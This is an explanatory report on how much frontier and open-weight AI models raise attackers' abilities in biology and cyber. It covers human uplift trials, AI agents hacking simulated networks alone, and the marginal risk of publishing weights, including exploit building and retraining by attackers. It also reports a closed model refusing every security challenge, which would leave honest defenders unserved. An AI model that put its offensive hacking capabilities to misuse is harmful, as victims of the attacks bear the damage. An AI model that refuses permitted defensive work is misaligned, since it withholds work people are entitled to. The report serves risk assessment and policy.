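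AI labs have mostly tested written plans. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other labs it assessed. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the uplift was 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues cite the trial as one reason Anthropic put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

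These ratios can't go into the cost formula because they compare grades, not success rates. A plan that earns 2.5 times as many points may still be unworkable. Anthropic ran two further trials for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives the results of both. Participants who wrote virology protocols with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, on planning a biological catastrophe, the graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

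If one critical error is enough to ruin an attempt, reducing the number in a protocol from seven to four doesn't prevent failure. The trend could still be an early warning, since the number of errors may continue to fall. But participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, so a difference of one error between models may be mostly noise.

### Why good plans may not lead to laboratory success

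If a project requires both a workable plan and the skill to carry it out, its success rate can't exceed the share of people who meet the harder requirement. Suppose 20 percent of novices can produce a workable plan and 5 percent of those can carry it out, so 1 percent succeed overall. A model that triples the share of novices with workable plans raises the overall rate to 3 percent. Even a model that gave every novice a workable plan could raise it only to 5 percent, unless it also helped with the lab work.

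Some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what a healthy cell looks like or how to hold a tool. Trained scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that AI helps researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

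However, missing hand skills explain less of the Active Site result than they first seemed to. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one of the core tasks, participants had to make choices on a computer before starting the physical work. Of the 60 people with AI who got that far, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, which made the physical work look like the obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a correct combination of choices in their last attempt, so up to 41 percent of those who could have succeeded did.

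The models in the 2025 trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. It still suggests that repeating the trial with current models could show more uplift.

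The trial also left out some of the largest costs, because it gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials. A real group would have to obtain both without attracting attention. Better advice can reduce the materials wasted on failed attempts, but the group would still have to pay for the laboratory. Physical attempts are also slower than attacks on software. An AI agent can attack a copy of a program a hundred times overnight, while a novice whose cells die has to wait for new ones to grow. Materials, equipment and practice may therefore remain the main constraint even if models become excellent at planning.

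Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to imagine a new trial with a larger effect, in which 25 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without it. In the cost formula, AI would then cut the expected attempts per success from 20 to 4. The median forecast for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. That forecast also covers accidental releases and is little more than informed guesswork, but the respondents evidently thought that much besides a lack of laboratory skill prevents novices from causing such an outbreak.

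### How much a null result is worth

The Active Site trial found no significant effect, but that does not mean AI had no effect. About one person in 15 succeeded without AI, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times that success rate. If the rate without AI is right, the trial is compatible with anything from one success for every 63 people with AI to one for every 6. The models could therefore have been a serious hindrance, or they could have more than halved the number of people needed for each success.

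Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial would need around 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had. The result is much better evidence against a very large effect, because the trial would probably have shown it if mid-2025 models had made novices five times as likely to succeed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, asks labs to state which effects their experiment was too small to detect. This matters most for trials with eight or ten participants, in which a null result is very weak evidence that there is no effect.

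Larger trials are expensive, but the main problem is how long they take. METR (2026), which had a researcher help run the Active Site trial, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says it occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four leading models came out during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A lab typically has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

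METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that labs run before each release. If a trial found a problem, the lab could tighten its safeguards. METR acknowledges that this works only if the lab can reverse the release. A warning six months after release is of little use for an open-weight model, because the lab can't recall the weights.

Participants also differ from real attackers in ways that can push the result in either direction. Paid students may give up sooner than a determined criminal, who can also choose an easier target and keep trying for a year, but the students don't have to hide from the police. Skill with AI matters too. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although pictures might have helped them find out what was going wrong. One researcher interviewed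 by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse how well users do with a model today with how well they will do after several years of practice. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so for released weights the later performance is what matters.

Keeping the control group from using AI is also getting harder. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and participants can use a chatbot at home. Either makes the measured uplift too small. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's control group admitted to some use of AI, though leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Companies can also change a hosted model during a trial. One interviewee, who was preparing a cyber study, noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse far more requests.

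### When the agent works alone

RAND's cyber trial was out of date by the time it appeared in May 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, describes giving the same challenges to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck. Most of the human participants in the trial had failed the harder challenges even with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot.

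One agent used progress that another had left on a target, so at least one run was easier than it should have been. But the difference in results is too large for this to explain. The targets also had no defenders who might have noticed the attack, though this was true for the human participants too.

Once agents can do this, a trial of people using chatbots may badly underestimate what an attacker could achieve. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found the same problem in biology, where models working alone often gave better answers than the novices using them. A lab could avoid the mistake by adding a third condition in which the model works alone, as Yu and colleagues did. Working alone, their agent outscored the average person using it but never got into the internal network, while 13 of the 20 people using it did. In almost half of their 1,131 interventions, participants told the agent what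 to do next, so human direction still seems to have mattered in that trial.

Human help may not matter for long. Yu and colleagues ran their agent without it only once, with a single model, and stronger models need less help. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built.

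Human trials can still measure whether an ordinary person can get an agent running and give it a sensible target. Sperisen and colleagues note that some non-technical people would find even installing Claude Code daunting, although a chatbot can talk them through it. Trials could also cover the stages of a crime after the break-in, such as bargaining with a victim or laundering the money. The trials by RAND and by Yu and colleagues both stopped at technical success.

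People's use of agents may also create risks for an attacker that a success rate doesn't measure. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with the agent attacked systems they had been told to leave alone, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. A criminal wouldn't care about permission, but hundreds of stray attacks on a monitored network could expose the operation.

In laboratory biology, somebody still has to do the physical work, so a test of the model alone can't replace a trial with people. Researchers can rerun a hacking benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but to repeat the Active Site trial they would have to find about 150 more people with very little laboratory experience.

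## Comparing a new model with what attackers already have

Attackers, unlike the control groups in most uplift trials, are rarely limited to a web browser. Anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 since late August 2026, so a lab that wants to know what its next model would add to attackers' capabilities has to compare it with GLM-5.3 and whatever else they can get.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

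Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for such comparisons in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, in February 2024. For each kind of misuse, the analyst

1. identifies the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources;
2. estimates how much of this harm already happens without open models;
3. lists the defences already in place;
4. looks for evidence that open models add to the harm;
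5. considers how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new;
6. states the uncertainties and assumptions.

They tried the method on two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers.

| Step | Searching software for flaws | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups, states | People targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot made over 100,000 images |
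| Existing defences | Layered security, bug bounties, the same tools in defenders' hands | Websites can take images down |
| Evidence of added harm | None known | Real cases; non-experts can target a specific person |
| Ease of defence | AI also helps to find and fix flaws | Hard, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People go on misusing models already released |

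They concluded that open models added little risk for software flaws and considerable risk for faked images.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Four, including those on cyberattacks and biological weapons, offered no evidence of marginal risk. The cyber study also left out the existing level of risk. A study with such gaps can still be sound, but it doesn't show that open models have made anything worse. The gaps also help explain why people argued without addressing each other's points. Some researchers were alarmed that an open model could describe dangerous pathogens accurately, but much of the same information was on Wikipedia.

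The reassuring answer about software flaws has become less convincing. In 2024 there was no known case of an attacker using an open model to find them. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment has since shown that an open model can build the whole exploit. The answer also depended on defenders having better tools than attackers, and researchers can measure how long that advantage lasts.

### The internet, closed rivals and open-weight models

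Suppose an attack costs $10,000 with the internet and ordinary tools, $4,000 with the best open-weight model, and $2,500 with the best closed model if its provider doesn't interfere. A lab is thinking of publishing a model that would lower the cost to $2,000.

| Baseline | Cost of the attack now | Reduction from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and ordinary tools | $10,000 | 80 percent |
| Best open-weight model | $4,000 | 50 percent |
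| Best closed model | $2,500 | 20 percent |

The $2,500 in the bottom row, which a lab that wants to publish will be tempted to use, applies only to an attacker who can use the closed model undisturbed. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models because dedicated teams watch for abuse and block it. He makes this point in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) as part of a larger case against restriction. If stolen accounts, disguised requests and interrupted runs add $3,000, the closed model costs $5,500. The attacker will then use the open model at $4,000, and the new model halves that cost.

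The baseline is therefore the cheapest option the attacker can use, as it was with rented phishing kits. It can differ between attackers, since a spy agency may have little trouble getting into a closed model and a beginner may not know how to run an open one. A lab also can't assume that attackers are unable to use rivals' closed models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that those models' safeguards can fail too, so somebody has to test them.

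### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for the closed models that had performed about as well.

They used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, and gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen tasks needed only a general technical background, 25 needed one to three years in security, 19 needed three to ten years, and 8 needed more than ten. The researchers also had the models attack simulated company networks. The one they describe in detail has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over, which they estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts at it, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

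| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: comparable closed model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Gap between release dates | 4 months | 5 months |
| Simulated network: comparable closed model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Gap between release dates | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |
| Estimated cost of a full network run | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI summarises this as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the gap for V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a closed model that was already behind the leading models when it was released.

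A full network run with either Opus model cost about $85, enough for 71 runs with V4-Pro. Those extra runs would help an attacker only if one of them got further than the others, since a model that always gets stuck at the same step would fail all 71 times. Comparing prices is more informative for tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, about 40 percent as much as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These are advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

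The simulated networks had no defenders who might react and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it had fewer of them and couldn't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Only eight of the 70 tasks were for experts, so they provide little evidence about the work that most worries labs.

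Measuring the gap in months has a drawback of its own, because closed models don't improve at a steady rate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a model four months older. But two much stronger closed models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, had come out between them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores on ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, of 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2, 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. So an open model four months behind scored little more than a third as high as the best closed model. AISI likewise warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

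In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the next version, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on hacking, based on about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test exploit writing. This gap is longer than AISI's, but that doesn't mean open models had slipped, because AISI used different tests and an earlier open model. Epoch AI found a shorter gap of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026, so a lab shouldn't use a general score to measure hacking ability. The gap in biology may be similar to the one in hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both.

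### GLM-5.3 against its predecessor and Mythos

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the results of Anthropic's tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks involving other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of 4 percent and Mythos Preview of 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic interprets this as crossing a threshold. That may be right, but a model that could do 2 percent of such tasks would have about a 13 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 of them.

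An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 spend a day looking for flaws in a popular browser, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from the visitor's computer.

Z.ai published less flattering comparisons because it compared GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the two models were nearly level on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws, with scores of 84.5 and 83.8 percent. But GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5, and completed 130 ExploitGym tasks, compared with 247.

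GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 is easier to establish. The news site KrASIA reports that Z.ai's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent without a new base model. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that its ability to write exploits had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano and colleagues note in Anthropic's study that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. They also found the model's safeguards weak.

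Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors can do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed. Still, comparing GLM-5.3 with the tools most attackers already had supports the conclusion. Mythos Preview could already do everything GLM-5.3 could, but only about fifty organisations had access to it. A criminal whose best tool had been GLM-5.2 gained an enormously better exploit writer within one summer.

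### What changes when a lab publishes the weights

A lab that keeps its weights can tolerate a small error in its estimate of the marginal risk, because it can tighten access later. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is much more useful to criminals than it appeared in tests, and would then cause $5 million of extra damage a month. If the lab notices and stops the misuse after two months, the expected damage is $1 million. If it has published the weights, the extra damage continues until attackers could have got an equally useful model elsewhere. The expected damage is then $2.5 million if a comparable open model is due in five months, and $12 million if none is due for two years.

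The calculation shows why the speed of rivals matters so much to the case for publishing. It also depends on those rivals publishing regardless of what the lab does. If they would have waited because the lab waited, the five-month figure is wrong.

Some monitoring is still possible after a model is released openly. People can run an open model on their own machines, on rented general-purpose computers, or through companies that specialise in hosting models. Kapoor and colleagues observe that those companies know which models they run, so a developer could arrange some screening with them. Most attackers would have trouble running a model as large as GLM-5.3 at home, which makes the hosts a useful place to screen. However, none of the hosts in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment blocked the work.

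A model's size keeps out fewer attackers as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of running GLM-5.2 on AISI's network halved every year, a $46 run would cost less than $6 after three years. Smaller models also catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year. A lab that publishes a model because only well-funded groups can run it is therefore relying on temporary protection.

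Attackers can also improve a model once its weights are published. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Because GLM-5.2 shares the same base model, anyone with its weights and enough computing power and skill could have attempted similar training. Saxe calls such retraining by attackers "gain-of-function", a term from virology. Testing the published model therefore gives only a lower bound on what a capable group could get it to do. For this reason, Tse and colleagues, in the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai, recommend that developers act at a lower level of measured ability if they plan to publish a model's weights than if they plan to offer it as a closed service.

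### The case for publishing anyway

The same framework divides the benefits of open weights into four groups: transparency, research, wider use, and a broader distribution of power. Z.ai builds its reputation by publishing weights, so it isn't a neutral judge, but most of the benefits are concrete. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need its parameters, which an online service doesn't provide. Outsiders can check a developer's claims on a copy that nobody can quietly change. Communities can adapt a model to a language that the big labs neglect. A hospital can use a model without sending patient records to another company.

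Defenders have similar reasons to want their own copy of a model. A company that has just been hacked may not want to send its logs and source code to an outside provider, and a closed model may refuse to examine the attacker's code. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused every challenge in the Cybench test described earlier, and honest users would presumably be refused too. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research.

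These benefits have limits. Kapoor and colleagues note that some research also needs the training data, which developers often don't release, and that open models don't make the chip industry less concentrated. They also concede that their six steps don't show a lab how to weigh benefits against marginal risk, or how to count what people lose if it doesn't publish.

Saxe argues that defenders gain more from AI than attackers because there are more of them, they have more computing power, and they can check software before anyone else sees it. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds little to the team's abilities, whereas defenders have a lot to catch up on. Since attackers already have open models, he thinks labs should offer their best closed models widely, with monitoring, so that defenders have something better.

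The argument about skilled teams is true of one determined attack on one organisation. It doesn't cover attacks that skilled teams skipped because the exploit cost too much, or attacks by people who lacked the skill. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that privately run agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. Both positions can be right, since open models can be a serious threat while restrictions on closed ones do little about it. In that case, how quickly defenders install fixes matters more than how many defenders there are.

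His case for American open-weight models rests on the danger of depending on Chinese ones. He asks readers to imagine that 80 percent of the AI work in democracies runs on models under indirect Chinese control, with permission to execute commands on important servers. He considers this far more dangerous than the help attackers would get from stronger American open models, though he gives no estimate of either risk. His argument is strongest for a model about as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, because publishing one would give customers an alternative and help attackers very little. A model much better at hacking would give customers the same independence but would also lower attackers' costs, and a lab might get most of the benefit by publishing a version with weaker hacking skills.

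Saxe also points out that the crisis people feared has not arrived. According to the Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3*, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by early October. Tom Uren, writing in Lawfare, expects that people will soon routinely run models as strong as Mythos 5 on desktop computers. He calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable and wants governments to concentrate on better security. Even if he is right about the long run, defenders could use a few extra months to improve security.

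### The drifting baseline

A baseline that drops with each release leads to the "boiling frog" problem that Ziosi and colleagues describe. In the earlier example, an exploit cost $40,000 to build and needed 1,000 targets to pay for itself. The problem would arise if five labs then released models one after another, and each model cut the exploit's current cost by 30 percent.

| Release | Cost of the exploit | Targets needed | Cut from previous release | Cut since the start |
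|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28,000 | 700 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | $19,600 | 490 | 30% | 51% |
| 3 | $13,720 | 343 | 30% | 66% |
| 4 | $9,604 | 240 | 30% | 76% |
| 5 | $6,723 | 168 | 30% | 83% |

If every lab withholds only models that cut the cost by more than half, all five publish. Together they make the exploit 83 percent cheaper, a cut that none of them would have allowed in a single release. One small cut may also cause most of the damage. A program with 200 users was safe through the first four releases and became worth attacking after the fifth. If there are thousands of programs of about that size, the last lab caused most of the new attacks, even though its cut was no larger than any other lab's.

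Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, in larger steps. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, then scored 32 percent in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.3, available by the end of August, scored 54 percent in Z.ai's own tests. That is a gain of 22 points over Kimi K3, but 33 points over GLM-5.2, the best open model in June. The scores come from different testers, so the exact differences are uncertain, but using a baseline only two months older makes the gain look about 50 percent larger.

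The fifth lab has a good defence, however. It can't undo the first four releases, and if it withholds its model, the exploit will still cost $9,604. The latest baseline is therefore the correct one for judging what this one decision will change. But each release also lowers the baseline for the next decision, and if the weights are open, the baseline never rises again unless defenders push attackers' costs back up.

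### A fixed date, a budget or a joint limit

One remedy is to measure every model against the tools available on a fixed date, say 1 January 2025. The second release in the table would then show a 51 percent cut, which exceeds the limit. Open-weight models make this easier because researchers can run a 2025 model unchanged in 2028, while companies retire their closed models. Researchers would still have to update the targets, because an exploit for a browser nobody uses any more is cheap and harmless.

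If a lab only compares new models with what attackers had on a fixed date, it would soon withhold models that give attackers no further help. After the fifth release, a sixth model that is no better at hacking than the fifth would still show an 83 percent cut in the cost of an attack since that date. Withholding it would deprive honest users of a useful model without making attacks more expensive. The lab could instead withhold a model only if the total cut since the fixed date exceeds 50 percent and the model itself cuts the cost by more than, say, 5 percent. This rule would stop the second release and allow the sixth. But it would also allow any number of models that each cut the cost by 4 percent, and seventeen of those would together halve it.

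A cumulative budget accounts for small steps by adding them up. It is easier to count in halvings than in percentages, because five successive cuts of 30 percent reduce the cost by 83 percent in total, not 150. A 30 percent cut is about 0.51 of a halving, so a lab with a budget of one halving a year could publish one such model, and a second would put it slightly over. The budget could also grow when defenders make attacks harder. If better security doubled the cost of an attack in a year, a release that halved it would only return the cost to its earlier level.

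But nobody can measure costs that finely. Epoch AI's Firefox exploits cost $1,000 each counting only the use of the model, and $17,000 including building the set-up. The difference is four halvings, or four years' budget. A lab would have to set its accounting rules first and keep to them when they became inconvenient. The budget would also limit only that lab, so three labs with a budget of one halving each could together cut the cost of an attack to an eighth. If they shared a single budget, the first to publish would use it up, so all three would have a reason to hurry.

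The remaining option is for labs to agree on limits together, using a common baseline and a common record of what each release adds. Tse and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel that considers shared risk thresholds urgently needed. Saxe thinks stopping the spread of these abilities would require more cooperation between the United States and China than they have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. Delaying the spread would require less cooperation, and Z.ai voluntarily delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks.

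An incomplete agreement could still help. If four of the five labs in the example held back and the fifth made its 30 percent cut, the exploit would cost $28,000 instead of $6,723. But if the fifth lab went on to make the other cuts itself, the agreement would only have delayed the drop to $6,723. How much an agreement helps depends largely on how much the labs that publish weights need the others' work to make progress.

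An agreement would also need somebody to test the models before publication. Anyone can check an open model afterwards, but by then it is too late to withhold it. CAISI, AISI and Japan's institute all published their assessments of Z.ai's models after the weights were out. For a joint limit to work, Chinese and American labs would each have to show unreleased models to testers whom the other country's labs trust.

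## How cheaper attacks change total harm

A lab can know exactly how much its model cuts the cost of an attack without knowing how much more damage will follow. If every attack became 90 percent cheaper, criminals could pay for ten times as many with the same budget. But total harm might only double, or it might grow fiftyfold if the lower cost makes a common type of attack profitable and groups that had never bothered with it start using it.

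### What limits attackers besides cost

Suppose a gang spends $100,000 a year on attacks that cost $10,000 each, so it breaks into ten companies. A new model cuts the cost to $1,000, and the gang could now break into a hundred. But its two negotiators can bargain with only 30 victims a year, and any break-in beyond that earns nothing, so the gang's attacks triple instead of growing tenfold.

The gang may not want to carry out 30 attacks, because each one risks getting its members caught and a cheaper exploit doesn't reduce that risk. If each attack has a 1 percent chance of leading the police to them, they have a 90 percent chance of getting through a year of ten attacks without being caught, a 74 percent chance with 30 attacks and a 37 percent chance with 100.

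At least one real gang seems to have run out of staff in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, describes an American company that tried to pay its extortionists. The gang replied: "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." Laundering the ransom also remains difficult. Max Henderson, who runs incident response at the consultancy Kroll, told Hinton (2026), in *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*, that laundering and building the encryption software were the two hardest jobs in hacking ten years ago. Gangs can now skip the encryption and threaten to publish stolen data instead.

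Attackers can run out of victims too. According to a security expert quoted in Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, when a cheap new exploit appears, ransomware gangs all use it immediately, scan the internet for vulnerable organisations, and have none left to attack within a couple of weeks. Each attack also shows defenders what to look for, and a wave of successful attacks may push software makers and their customers to spend more on security. The institute compares this response to a thermostat.

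These limits matter less when AI makes attacks more effective rather than more numerous. If a model doubles an attack's chance of success, it doubles the number of victims without adding any attempts for anyone to notice. Fear of arrest or retaliation also does little to restrain newcomers who have nothing to lose or who live where nobody will prosecute them.

### Multiplying steps into damages

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, offers a way to put a dollar figure on all this. For each type of attack, it multiplies four quantities:

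expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to get through every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. An attack with five steps that each work 55 percent of the time succeeds about 5 percent of the time. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 60 percent, the whole attack succeeds about 8 percent of the time.

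Moderate changes therefore compound. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5 percent chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 8 percent, brings in 20 more groups and lets each group make 30 attempts a year, the expected damage rises to about $58 million, although none of the four quantities has grown by more than 60 percent.

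Experts estimate each quantity twice, once for attackers without AI and once for attackers with a model that reaches a certain score on, say, a hacking benchmark. Because they are unsure, they give ranges, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. A lab could then say that, with a model at a given score, there is a 90 percent chance that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. People can later check such a statement against real losses. If the calculation predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses hardly change, it needs revising.

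Critics object that a change in one of the four quantities also changes the others. When an attack becomes more profitable, more groups take it up and each group tries more often. As losses mount, companies improve their defences and fewer easy victims remain. In the example, the same measured model ability could therefore lead to very different levels of harm. Expected damage is $144 million if the higher success rate attracts 300 groups instead of 120, but $29 million if the number of groups stays at 120 and companies buy better backups that cut the success rate to 4 percent.

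SaferAI's researchers accept that treating the quantities as independent is a limitation, but describing how each depends on the others would require experts to make even more guesses. The alternative is to ask experts directly for total damage. They may allow for such reactions, but nobody can check whether they did, or whether they were all picturing the same attack. It seems sensible to do both and investigate any large difference between the results.

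### GovAI's estimate for computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines a rare and very destructive kind of attack: data-damaging worms, which spread from machine to machine by themselves and encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage in 2017, and that NotPetya, a worm aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world the same year, caused about $10 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours. They think either worm could have caused something like $100 billion of damage with modest changes to its code.

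The study identifies one main bottleneck, which it calls an elite exploit. Such an exploit spreads without the victim doing anything, lets the attacker run programs with extensive rights, and works on widely used software. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months other attackers had used them in both worms. Those attackers evidently had, or could get, everything else a worm required.

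It is less clear whether many people would want to release a worm. Halstead and Righetti point out that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, and they expect many to do so again if AI makes it possible. But those hackers could not demand ransoms in cryptocurrency, and someone with an elite exploit today may prefer to rob a few hundred companies quietly instead of releasing a worm.

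Their risk model combines the number of people who could build a worm, the chance that each would release one, and the damage it would do. The model covers only the damage from the first big worm, because that worm would probably change how everyone behaves. To use made-up numbers, if each capable person has a 0.1 percent chance of releasing a worm in a given year, ten such people produce a 1 percent chance of at least one worm. With 250 people the chance is 22 percent, and with ten times as many it is 92 percent, only about four times as high.

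The direct estimates come from a survey that GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute conducted between July 2025 and January 2026. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which it provided "Elite Exploit Uplift". This meant that a study at the end of 2025 would find that frontier models enable 25 percent of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. By default, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the models and that no safeguards applied.

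| Estimate | Effect of Elite Exploit Uplift |
|---|---|
| Expected damage from the first worm, by the risk model | Up by roughly $1–10 billion a year |
| Chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026, median answer | Roughly triples |
| Total expected damage from such worms in 2026, median answer | Grows two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |

A tripling looks small for a change that would give elite exploits to a quarter of all moderately skilled hackers. Respondents presumably thought that states, which can already build such exploits, account for much of the existing risk, or that most of the newly capable hackers would use their skill for something else.

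The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per wave, so replacing a few of them could have changed the medians considerably. Respondents had also read an earlier version of the study, so their answers are not fully independent of its argument. They broadly agreed on the size of the total risk but disagreed strongly about its parts, especially how willing states are to launch worms and how skilled mid-level attackers are. Some of the agreement may therefore come from errors that cancel out. Halstead and Righetti treat the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. These are still useful to a lab, because if the extra damage is anywhere near $1 billion a year, it is worth paying for tests that target this ability.

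The median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts predate Mythos Preview and now look conservative, according to the study, which does not rule out that an open-weight model as strong as Mythos, without safeguards, would already be enough. But the Firefox and Windows exploits described earlier would not count as elite, because they could not spread from machine to machine on their own.

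### Finding flaws is cheap, but fixing them takes people

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Whether this helps depends on what happens after the model reports one. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* divides the cost of a defensive search into five parts:

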